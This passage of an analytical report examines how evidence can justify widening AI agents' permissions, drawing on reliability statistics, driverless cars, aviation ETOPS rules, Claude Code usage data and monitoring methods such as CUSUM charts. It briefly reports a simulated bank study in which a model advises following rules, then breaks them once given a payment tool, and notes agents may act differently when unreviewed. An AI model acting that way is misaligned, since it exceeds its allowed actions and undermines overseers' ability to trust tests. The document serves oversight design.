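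Forbidding early looks at the results would prevent this but would be dangerous in a live trial, where someone must be able to stop a bad agent. Statisticians have therefore developed tests that stay valid however often anyone looks. One kind uses a confidence sequence, a series of ranges for the true rate, with a new range calculated after every case. A 95 percent sequence has at least a 95 percent chance that *every* range in it contains the true rate.

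*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple way to build one, by dividing the permitted risk of error, δ, among all possible looks. The look after n cases gets

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ even if testing never ends. The range is the observed rate plus or minus √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n). With δ at 5 percent, the margin after 1,000 cases is 9.5 percentage points on either side, far too wide to tell an agent with a 1 percent rate from one with a 2 percent rate.

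A test can do much better if it focuses on a particular failure rate. Suppose an issuer wants to reject agents that fail at least 2 percent of the time and expects a good agent to fail 0.5 percent of the time. An agent starts with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each failure multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. The agent passes if its score ever reaches 20.

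At a failure rate of 2 percent, the gains and losses balance on average, because 0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1. At a higher failure rate, the score falls on average. An agent that fails at least 2 percent of the time therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, even if someone checks after every case.

An agent with no failures passes after 198 cases. A test that checks the results only once would need 149, so being able to check at any time requires 49 more cases. Each failure adds about 91 successes to the number required. The score must carry over from one batch to the next, because resetting it after a bad batch would bring back the original problem.

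This is a version of a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a more general form for teams of agents, and in their experiments it wrongly passed a team at most 4.7 percent of the time. Such tests work even when cases aren't independent, as long as a bad agent's chance of failing the next case is at least 2 percent, whatever happened in earlier cases. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* noted in April 2026 that nobody had yet applied these methods to judging evidence for AI governance.

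### Failures too rare to count

Better statistical methods can't make up for a shortage of cases when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over flight controls. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failure can show. For an observer with no other information, the chance that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will last another t hours is

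t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. For there to be an even chance that it will run for another billion hours without a failure, an observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failure.

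In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated test times for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in real use but can process test inputs quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 16 days. Many agents could benefit from this, because testers can run copies in parallel on simulated cases. But someone has to judge each answer, and if that requires a doctor, testing can go no faster than the doctor can judge the answers.

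The same limits apply to safety tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight sets of tests and found them large enough to test for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If a model gives no harmful responses to 299 independent prompts, testers can reject a harm rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. To reject a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 prompts with no harmful responses, by the rule of three.

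### What driverless cars have shown since

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND Corporation, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it did no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

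If the fleet had deaths, measuring its death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

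Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo had earlier reported a pace of more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, its fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A true average of up to about eight crashes over that distance could plausibly produce a count of three, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with a federal regulator, and anyone can download the data.

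The evidence on deaths alone is still limited. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of 95 percent confidence. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately.

The record also has a limited scope. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo's main cities get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to the fleet's use of pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo combines miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The combined record is reasonable for measuring the technology's overall effect on safety, but it is weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Waymo evaluates each new version separately before release.

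Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds, because Waymo collected most of these miles after opening its service to the public. Waymo's record shows that a company can eventually gather strong evidence on serious injuries if it can justify starting without that evidence.

### When counting is not enough

An issuer can justify an early start by using what people already know about a system. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that earlier evidence is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen a failure. Suppose an agent's previous version handled 1,000 cases without a failure, and the issuer counts each as a fifth of a new case. After 250 clean cases with the new version, the issuer would count 450 in total, and the upper bound on the failure rate would fall from 1.2 to about 0.7 percent. This result depends heavily on the one-fifth weight, so the issuer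 should publish that weight and the reasons for choosing it.

When a system can be tested for only a small fraction of the time it must run, earlier evidence can't make up the difference. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, observers want an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. They would have to be nearly that confident before testing began. A developer's record doesn't help much either. If ten earlier products from the same process all met the standard and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92 percent.

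Stress tests can provide more information per case than ordinary benchmarks. In Kaur's example, a test provokes harmful behaviour in 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. Passing it once lowers the odds that a system is dangerous by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much. But if the stress test provokes harmful behaviour in 90 percent of both kinds of system, passing it provides no information about which kind a system is.

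Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the method, and real ones are hard to find. Engineers can load a bridge beyond its normal traffic and know that ordinary use will strain it less. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software usually has no such scale of stress, so they saw stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs. Testers could estimate Kaur's two rates by running the test on agents with known faults and on the same agents after repair, though an unknown fault might behave differently.

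Reconstructing past accidents is another way to test rare situations. Waymo simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

An institution can also limit the damage a failure would do, and then it needs less proof of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also need separate safety mechanisms.

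A bank could limit its losses from a payment agent by capping the number and size of its payments. If the agent has made 1,000 payments without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3 percent. With a cap of 100 payments a day of up to $1,000 each, the expected loss at that rate is at most $300 a day. Even if every payment goes wrong, the bank can't lose more than $100,000 in a day.

The cap is also much easier to test than the agent's judgment, because a program can check whether the software blocked a payment. At a tenth of a second per attempt, testers could try 30,000 forbidden payments in 50 minutes. They would still need other evidence about payments within the cap that go to the wrong account.

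## What should it take to widen an agent's scope?

Suppose a bank's payment agent makes 1,000 payments without an error under a cap of $1,000 each. The bank could widen the agent's scope by no longer having managers approve each payment, letting it make foreign payments as well as domestic ones, offering it to every branch, or raising the cap to $100,000. The 1,000 payments support some of these changes much better than others.

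### How far old evidence carries over

Old evidence carries over best when only the supervision changes, because the agent still handles the same cases and takes the same actions. The relevant figure is its error rate before review. If 2 percent of its proposals are wrong and clerks catch half of those, customers see a 1 percent error rate, which rises to 2 percent when the clerks stop checking. The agent may also behave differently when nobody reviews its work beforehand. The bank can test for this by releasing a random share of payments without approval and checking them afterwards.

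The evidence carries over to new kinds of case only as far as they resemble the old ones. A foreign payment involves some familiar steps, such as matching names to accounts, and some new ones, such as converting currency and checking sanctions lists. The resemblance is easy to overestimate, as the kidney model's failure in its silent trial showed.

Adding users can increase the total harm even if the error rate stays the same. At an error rate of 0.3 percent, an agent makes about two errors a week if it handles 100 payments a day, and about 210 if it handles 10,000. Later users may also differ from the first ones, who are often volunteers or staff familiar with the agent's quirks. A wider release therefore needs a lower error rate or tighter limits on the damage from each error.

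An agent's past record is weakest as evidence when the new actions are harder to undo. Suppose an agent gets 5 percent of its case notes wrong at first but corrects nine in ten of those mistakes before anyone reads them, so its record shows 99.5 percent correct. If it released wire transfers with the same initial error rate, 5 percent would go wrong, because it couldn't correct a transfer after the money had left.

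Most records also contain few irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 clean actions would include about eight irreversible ones. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3 percent for all 1,000 actions, but 31 percent for the eight irreversible ones.

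The bank could collect better evidence by having software hold each of the agent's transfers for an hour. Staff would check the transfers during that hour and count every mistake as a failure, even if the agent noticed it and cancelled the transfer in time.

### A promotion rule on invented numbers

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an explicit rule for giving an agent more autonomy, one skill at a time. The agent begins by watching people work. It then drafts in a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews everything. At the next tier its work takes effect once a person endorses it, and at the last tier it works alone under monitoring. A person's authorisation is enough to move the agent from watching to drafting, but each later promotion must satisfy a formula.

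The formula uses the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a window of consecutive outputs that a person had to correct. After window t, the agent can move up only if

ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3)  and  ρ(t) ≤ τ

Widening an agent's scope requires improvement over three windows and a low rate of remaining corrections. If the institution has a validated way to score quality, a set proportion of outputs must also reach an acceptable score. A person must also authorise the wider scope on the record.

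The system moves the skill down a tier without anyone's approval when the correction rate exceeds a separate limit or the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar cases becomes too high. To return to the higher tier, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

Weber and Taneja don't give values for the limits, so the numbers in this example are invented. An agent repairs failed payments, and a clerk endorses each repair. Each window covers 100 repairs. The agent may work alone if its correction rate is at most 3 percent and at least 95 percent of its repairs reach the quality score. It loses that permission if the correction rate rises above 6 percent.

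| Window | Corrections | Corrections three windows earlier | Repairs with an acceptable score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | None to compare | 85% | Clerk keeps endorsing |
| 2 | 9 | None to compare | 89% | Clerk keeps endorsing |
| 3 | 7 | None to compare | 92% | Clerk keeps endorsing |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 96% | Too many corrections |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 94% | Quality too low |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 97% | Manager authorises promotion |
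| 7 | 3 | 4 | 96% | Agent works alone |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 90% | Automatic demotion |

### Where the rule goes wrong

The improvement condition can block an agent that is already excellent. An agent with no corrections in any window never qualifies, because its count cannot fall below zero. An agent whose true correction rate stays at 1 percent can pass only when its current window happens to have fewer corrections than the earlier one. With windows of 100 and the 3 percent limit, it meets both correction conditions about 35 percent of the time. A worse agent, with a steady rate of 3 percent, meets them slightly more often, about 37 percent of the time.

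The rule also lets some bad agents through. An agent with a steady correction rate of 5 percent has about an even chance of meeting both conditions at least once in three consecutive windows. A better rule would drop the improvement condition for agents already below the limit and compare the limit with an upper bound on the correction rate instead of the raw rate.

The correction rate also becomes harder to interpret after promotion. While a clerk endorses every repair, the rate covers all of the agent's work. Once the agent works alone, people step in only for exceptions, so the rate may fall just because they check fewer repairs. If the agent gets 10 percent of repairs wrong and staff check a tenth of all repairs, they would correct about one repair in every 100, far below the demotion limit of 6. The bank would need to divide the corrections by the number of repairs staff checked, not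 the number the agent made. Weber and Taneja do address the related problem of reviewers who stop paying attention, and recommend planting errors from time to time.

The promotion rule is worth testing, but it has no track record yet, and Weber and Taneja's proof of concept doesn't test it. In their study, one language model wrote professional advice and another scored it on six qualities, using 40 to 60 prompts for each condition. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the researchers turned a professional's materials into structured guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different way of generating answers restored it. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that they did not report confidence intervals or significance tests, and that the scores came before any human check. They also work for Pheo, a company that would benefit from demand for such a system.

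### Trainee doctors

Medical schools and hospitals have a longer history of widening permission one task at a time. In 2005, the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed "entrustable professional activities". Each is a piece of real work, such as handing over a patient to the next shift, that a supervisor can entrust to a trainee. The trainee first observes, then works with a supervisor in the room, then with one nearby, then alone, and finally supervises others. A trainee can be at different levels for different activities.

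Supervisors base the decision on several observed cases, preferably with different observers, and on whether the trainee is honest about mistakes and asks for help in time. A supervisor can trust a trainee with one case on one night, but a committee usually reviews the whole record to decide on a lasting change of level. An institution could separate these decisions for agents too, so that a manager's exception on a busy evening doesn't become the agent's permanent scope.

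Supervisors may also ask how the trainee would have handled the case if, for instance, the patient had been pregnant. An agent's answer to such a question is weaker evidence than a trainee's. Yu and colleagues' simulated bank showed that a model can give advice that follows the rules and then break them when it has a payment tool. Testers should therefore change the case and run the agent again with its tools.

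### California's driverless cars

California requires companies to qualify in stages before they can run commercial driverless services. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April. A company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run such a service. Heavy trucks must cover ten times those distances.

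California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* names seven changes for which a company has to amend its commercial permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours

For light vehicles, the application requires another 25,000 test miles, half the original requirement. The company must also update its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles are safe. The company therefore gets partial credit for its old record, but the credit is the same whether it wants to run an hour later at night or move to a new city. The list doesn't include a larger fleet or a new version of the driving software.

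The required distances are short. A hundred cars driving at 25 miles per hour would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. The mileage is an entry requirement, and the DMV's decision depends much more on the safety case and on reports of collisions, hard braking and stranded vehicles. The rules set no maximum for these incidents. The DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out.

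California's rules are more precise about narrowing permissions. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car, instead of imposing a full suspension like the one it gave the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it fixed the problem. Commercial permits have no end date, whereas Hsu and colleagues' Profiles for agents last a month.

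### Airliners far from an airport

Aviation offers the clearest precedent for tying wider permission to measured reliability. A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over the ocean has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. American rules therefore keep such aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at single-engine speed, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves longer distances. These approvals are called ETOPS, for "extended operations". FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes how the limit under these approvals rose to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, with 207 minutes available on some North Pacific flights from 2000.

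The standard route to approval in FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* requires aircraft with the same combination of airframe and engine to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours worldwide, with a low enough rate of engine shutdowns in flight. The last column of the table shows the chance that the remaining engine would also fail during the longest permitted diversion, assuming that failures are independent and occur at the maximum allowed rate.

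| Permitted diversion | Maximum shutdowns | Chance that the second engine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 1 per 20,000 engine-hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 1 per 50,000 engine-hours | About 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes (calculated for 240) | 1 per 100,000 engine-hours | 1 in 25,000 |

The standard tightens faster than the distance grows, so the calculated risk falls even as aircraft fly further from an airport. A bank could likewise require a lower error rate whenever it raises a payment cap. If the cap rises tenfold, the error rate would have to fall more than tenfold to reduce the expected loss per payment.

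Each airline also needs its own approval. The 1985 guidance required a year's experience with the aircraft before 120-minute flights, and airlines later needed a year of 120-minute flights before 180-minute ones. For diversions beyond 240 minutes, the FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121* still requires two years of experience at 180 minutes or more, including one at 240. After approval, the FAA's reliability rules continue to require manufacturers to help keep the worldwide shutdown rate within the limit for the aircraft's approval.

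Experience on a related aircraft can count towards the 250,000 hours, but a significant share must come from the candidate aircraft. Manufacturers can also use the Early ETOPS route, which replaces the service record with design analysis, engine tests and flights that simulate the longest diversions. A mixed route requires 15,000 engine-hours and most of the same tests. The FAA reported in 2008 that most airline approvals granted since it introduced an accelerated process had not required experience with the particular aircraft and engine.

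Agent developers will want a similar shortcut, since a new model could otherwise be out of date before it had earned its permissions. But aviation engineers have decades of data on why engines fail, and they can take an engine apart after a test and check it for wear. Testers have no comparable way to inspect an agent, so a test programme should replace less of an agent's service record than of an engine's.

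### How users widen agents' freedom now

Most users give an agent more freedom without following any formal rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

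Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concluded that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent's work may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

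The longest stretches of independent work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest 0.1 percent of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns didn't jump in length when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product's design mattered as well as the model's ability. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent seems to have earned its wider scope by performing better, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

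When people used agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical in a long task. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require it, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has an interest in that answer because it sells these agents, but its later data also suggest that step-by-step approval works poorly.

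Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to act but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. People may give more thought to a plan than to each command in a long series, so an institution might get better oversight by asking for approval at fewer, more important points.

By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python. A user tired of approving harmless test scripts might write such a rule and unintentionally permit a script that deletes a database. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off entirely.

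On 14 August, Anthropic began making automated checks, rather than user approval of each action, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though users could still choose another setting. The change affected how much independence many agents had by default, regardless of the record each had built up where it was used. An institution that issues credentials would have to lock this setting itself, or a vendor's update could raise an agent's autonomy tier without anyone at the institution deciding to do so.

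### Would permissions ever narrow again?

Critics of earned expansion can argue that it makes an agent's permissions easier to widen than to narrow. Companies save money when they promote an agent and lose money when they demote it, so they have a reason to find evidence for promotion and explain away evidence against it. Weber and Taneja's rule requires a person's authorisation, but that person could be a manager with a target for cutting review costs. Once the bank has moved its clerks to other jobs, an automatic demotion would leave nobody to endorse the payments.

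The history of ETOPS gives this worry some support, because commercial pressure influenced the rules. The FAA says it issued the 1985 guidance in response to the industry's wishes, and the 207-minute limit at the industry's request. In 1988, when the limit rose from 120 to 180 minutes, the FAA removed a 15 percent allowance on the 120-minute limit, then restored it in 1994. But engines had also become more reliable, and the FAA demanded lower shutdown rates for longer diversions. It also made the rules stricter by extending many ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines, after data showed that they diverted about as often as twins.

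The ETOPS rules also keep the widest permissions from becoming routine. An airline with 207-minute authority may use it only for an individual flight when no suitable airport is available within 180 minutes, and it must track how often it does so. A bank could similarly let an agent release large payments on its own only when a deadline falls outside office hours, and review every such payment. It could also promote the agent only if enough trained clerks remain to take the work back, and test that arrangement once a quarter.

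Expiry dates help because the wider permission lapses if the company does nothing. An institution also doesn't have to widen an agent's scope just because the agent is capable. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent with low autonomy may be preferable where people need to keep practising a skill. For example, clerks who never repair a payment may not be able to take over when the agent fails.

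### A good record on easy cases

An agent may also have a clean record only because its work was easy. Staff tend to give a new agent simple jobs, and an agent that escalates when it is uncertain leaves its hardest cases out of its record. Suppose an agent closes 900 of 1,000 fraud alerts with a 1 percent error rate and sends the other 100 to an analyst. If the bank then lets it handle all 1,000 and it gets 20 percent of those 100 wrong, its errors rise from nine to 29.

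The bank can reduce this risk by running the agent silently on the alerts it escalates and comparing its decisions with the analyst's. It can also require a minimum number of cases of each type before promoting the agent. Aviation regulators require even an aircraft with 250,000 engine-hours to pass a flight test in which the crew diverts with one engine out and the worst system failures that could occur in service. For a payment agent, testers could cut off a tool halfway through a transfer or supply two contradictory account records, then check whether the agent stops safely.

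Some actions are too rare to produce enough evidence of an agent's reliability. If a bank makes five payments a year of more than $10 million, an agent would need 200 years to handle 1,000 of them. Simulations could show how it prepares such payments, but the bank has good reason to require a person's approval permanently, because the stakes are high and removing that step would save little work.

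## What must be watched afterwards, and what should end a credential?

An agent can lose the reliability that justified its wide permissions, even if nobody at the institution decides to change anything. Its tests cover one deployment during one period, so the issuer needs a way to notice when they no longer apply and to withdraw permissions before much harm follows.

### Why a test result goes out of date

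After an agent receives a credential, the vendor may update the model, or staff may connect a new tool or widen an access key. The cases may change, as when a bank buys a competitor and takes on its customers. Supervision may also slacken, so that clerks who caught errors in the first month approve by habit in the sixth. Hsu and colleagues warn that an agent can lose its limits in this way "without any explicit institutional decision."

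Drift is a change in a system's performance, or in the cases it handles, after testing. One example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Its estimates matched official figures closely at first, but David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 it estimated more than twice the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

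Lazer and colleagues thought the most likely cause was Google's changes to its own search engine, which had begun to suggest related search terms. If so, engineers working on one product made another less accurate without changing its model. Google Flu Trends was much simpler than an agent, and its errors were easy to check because official figures arrived a week or two later. A simple comparison with those figures would have shown the pattern within months. Most agents have no official figures to check against, so their owners have to create a basis for comparison.

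### Logs, samples, outcomes and reports

Suppose a bank's agent repairs 2,000 failed payments a week, of which 100 are large. (The figures are invented.) Monitoring starts with a log that records, for every action, the case, the model version, the tools and access rights in force, what the agent did, who approved it and how quickly. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Each day a program compares the running configuration with the one in the credential, so it can raise an alert if an access key's permissions have been widened, before any payment goes wrong. This check misses changes the vendor makes to the model without changing its name. The bank can look for those by giving the agent the same test cases every day and comparing the answers.

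Logging is difficult in a large organisation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on practitioners' views from three workshops that NIST ran in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Practitioners described logs scattered across separate systems. Some logs contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Employees also use AI services through personal accounts, which the employer cannot see.

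The second step is to have people review a sample of the agent's work. The bank picks 100 payments at random each week, which gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but includes only about five large payments, so reviewers also check 40 more large ones. The two samples need separate records because errors are more common in large payments, and combining the samples could make the agent seem much less reliable than before even if its error rate had not changed. If reviewers find two errors in the random 100 and four in the extra 40, the combined rate is 4.3 percent, but the overall rate may still be 2 percent, as it was earlier.

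Rao and colleagues report a widespread worry that human review can't keep pace as a system gains users. Random sampling partly addresses this, because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many cases reviewers check and hardly at all on how many the agent handles. Checking 100 random payments gives about as precise an estimate of the error rate for 20,000 payments as for 2,000. But if the number of errors also grows tenfold, the bank has good reason to pay for a larger sample to find a problem sooner.

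Reviewers can miss errors that only become visible later, so the third step is to record how cases turned out. A customer may report a misdirected payment within days, but a wrongly dismissed money-laundering alert may not be discovered for years, if ever. Research that Rao and colleagues cite describes correct answers for live cases as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable." Until outcomes are known, the bank can watch for earlier signs, such as a rise in foreign payments, more tool failures or fewer requests for help. Each is a reason to review more cases, though none proves that the agent is making more mistakes.

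Finally, staff and customers need a way to report incidents. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for example, requires monthly reports of complaints and known harm. Participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations have little incentive to report incidents and that people don't know where to report them. One predicted that only unhappy users would answer automatic surveys. A month without reports is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The bank would learn more if reports went to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the agent, and if staff could report near misses without being blamed.

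Rao and colleagues also found no agreement on how often to monitor, who should do it, or what to do about an anomaly. Their study records what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is or test remedies. Reviews in 2026 found gaps in AI laboratories' own monitoring, so the difficulties aren't confined to companies that buy AI systems.

### An alarm rule

A reviewer who finds five errors in one week's sample of 100 can't tell whether the agent has become worse or the week was unlucky. An agent with a true error rate of 2 percent will have five or more errors in about one week in 20. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart deals with this by adding up small excesses over the expected number of errors across several weeks.

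Suppose the agent had a 2 percent error rate in its tests, and the bank wants to know if the rate reaches 5 percent. The chart uses a reference value between the two, here three errors a week. Each week's score is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 3)

where xₜ is the number of errors in that week's random sample. A week with more than three errors raises the score and a week with fewer lowers it. The score can't fall below zero, so a long good spell doesn't hide a later decline. In this example, the vendor updates the model after week 4.

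| Week | Errors in 100 cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 |

The bank's alarm sounds in week 6 if the threshold is a score of 4, and in week 8 if it is 6. A lower threshold detects a real decline sooner but produces more false alarms. The next table shows the averages, assuming that errors are independent and the score starts at zero.

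| Alarm sounds at | Time between false alarms, at a 2% error rate | Time to detect a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 4 | 91 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 6 | 459 weeks | 3.6 weeks |

A rise in the error rate from 2 to 5 percent means 60 extra errors in 2,000 payments. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 therefore allows about 60 more wrong payments each time such a rise occurs, but it reduces false alarms from about once in 21 months to once in nine years. The bank could use both thresholds, doubling the sample at 4 and restoring approval of every payment at 6.

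The chart also does better than a simple rule based on single weeks. If the bank waited for seven errors in one week before raising an alarm, it would have a false alarm every 246 weeks and take 4.3 weeks to detect the rise. A CUSUM with its threshold at 6 gives fewer false alarms and detects the rise sooner. In the example, the single-week rule would not have raised an alarm by week 8.

But the chart is slow to detect small changes. If the error rate rises only to 3 percent, the expected number of errors equals the reference value, so an alarm requires an unusual run of errors. A bank that wants to catch such a rise quickly needs a larger sample or a lower reference value. A bank running 100 separate agents, each with a threshold of 4, would get about one false alarm a week even if every agent were performing as well as in its tests, and staff could soon start to ignore the alarms.

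Review delays add directly to the detection time. If reviewers take four weeks to judge each sample, the average time to an alarm at a threshold of 4 rises from 2.6 weeks to 6.6. If reviewers become less attentive, the score can fall while the agent gets worse, so the bank has to keep testing them with planted errors.

The bank should respond to some events immediately, without waiting for a chart to show a problem. Even one attempt to make a forbidden transfer violates a minimum requirement, and so does the absence of a required approval step from the running system. In either case, the bank should stop the affected work before investigating.

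### Which updates need a full retest?

The bank doesn't need to wait for errors when it already knows that something important has changed. Hsu and colleagues would attach a list of invalidation triggers to each Agent Reliability Profile, in a form that software can read. Changes that would ordinarily void a Profile include:

- a new operational design domain
- a more consequential class of action
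- the loss of a critical control
- changed access or ownership
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other
- a change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour

Most items on the list are easy to recognise, but the last one is hard. Almost any model update can change tested behaviour, and nobody can be sure it hasn't without testing. If every update required a full assessment, a bank might spend most of its time retesting or stay on an old model with known security flaws. If the vendor decided which updates mattered, it would have an incentive to call them minor.

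Hsu and colleagues therefore want the scheme to distinguish between changes that void a Profile, changes that need partial retesting and changes that have no effect. They leave much of the sorting to institutions. The bank in this example could start with the following rules.

| Change | Effect on the credential | Tests required |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for managers' monthly report | None | None |
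| Clearer instructions for one type of payment | Suspended for that type | That type in full, a sample of the others, and every floor |
| New model version for the same work | Suspended until retested | A comparison with the old version, and every floor |
| New tool for releasing payments | Void | A full assessment as a new deployment |

Comparing two versions can take much less work than testing the new one from scratch. The bank gives both versions the same 1,000 saved cases. If they reach the same decision in 970, both are right or both are wrong in each of those cases, so reviewers need to judge only the other 30. Suppose the old version was wrong in ten of the 30 and the new one in 14. The new version's error rate across all 1,000 cases is then 0.4 percentage points higher, whatever the error rate on the other 970.

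This method works well for single decisions but less well for long tasks, in which an early difference changes everything that follows. Saved cases also can't show how the new version handles situations the bank hasn't met. Small losses can also accumulate. If the bank accepts ten updates in a row that each raise the error rate by 0.4 points, the rate rises by four points. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the one that originally earned the credential as well as the previous one.

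An expiry date helps protect against changes that nobody thought to list. Hsu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the presumption could be reversed, so that a Profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it using fresh information. That would catch a forgotten agent whose owner has left the company, but it would do little good if the new owner renewed the Profile without checking anything.

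### Approving changes in advance

American medical regulation offers a way to allow updates without a new application each time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes.

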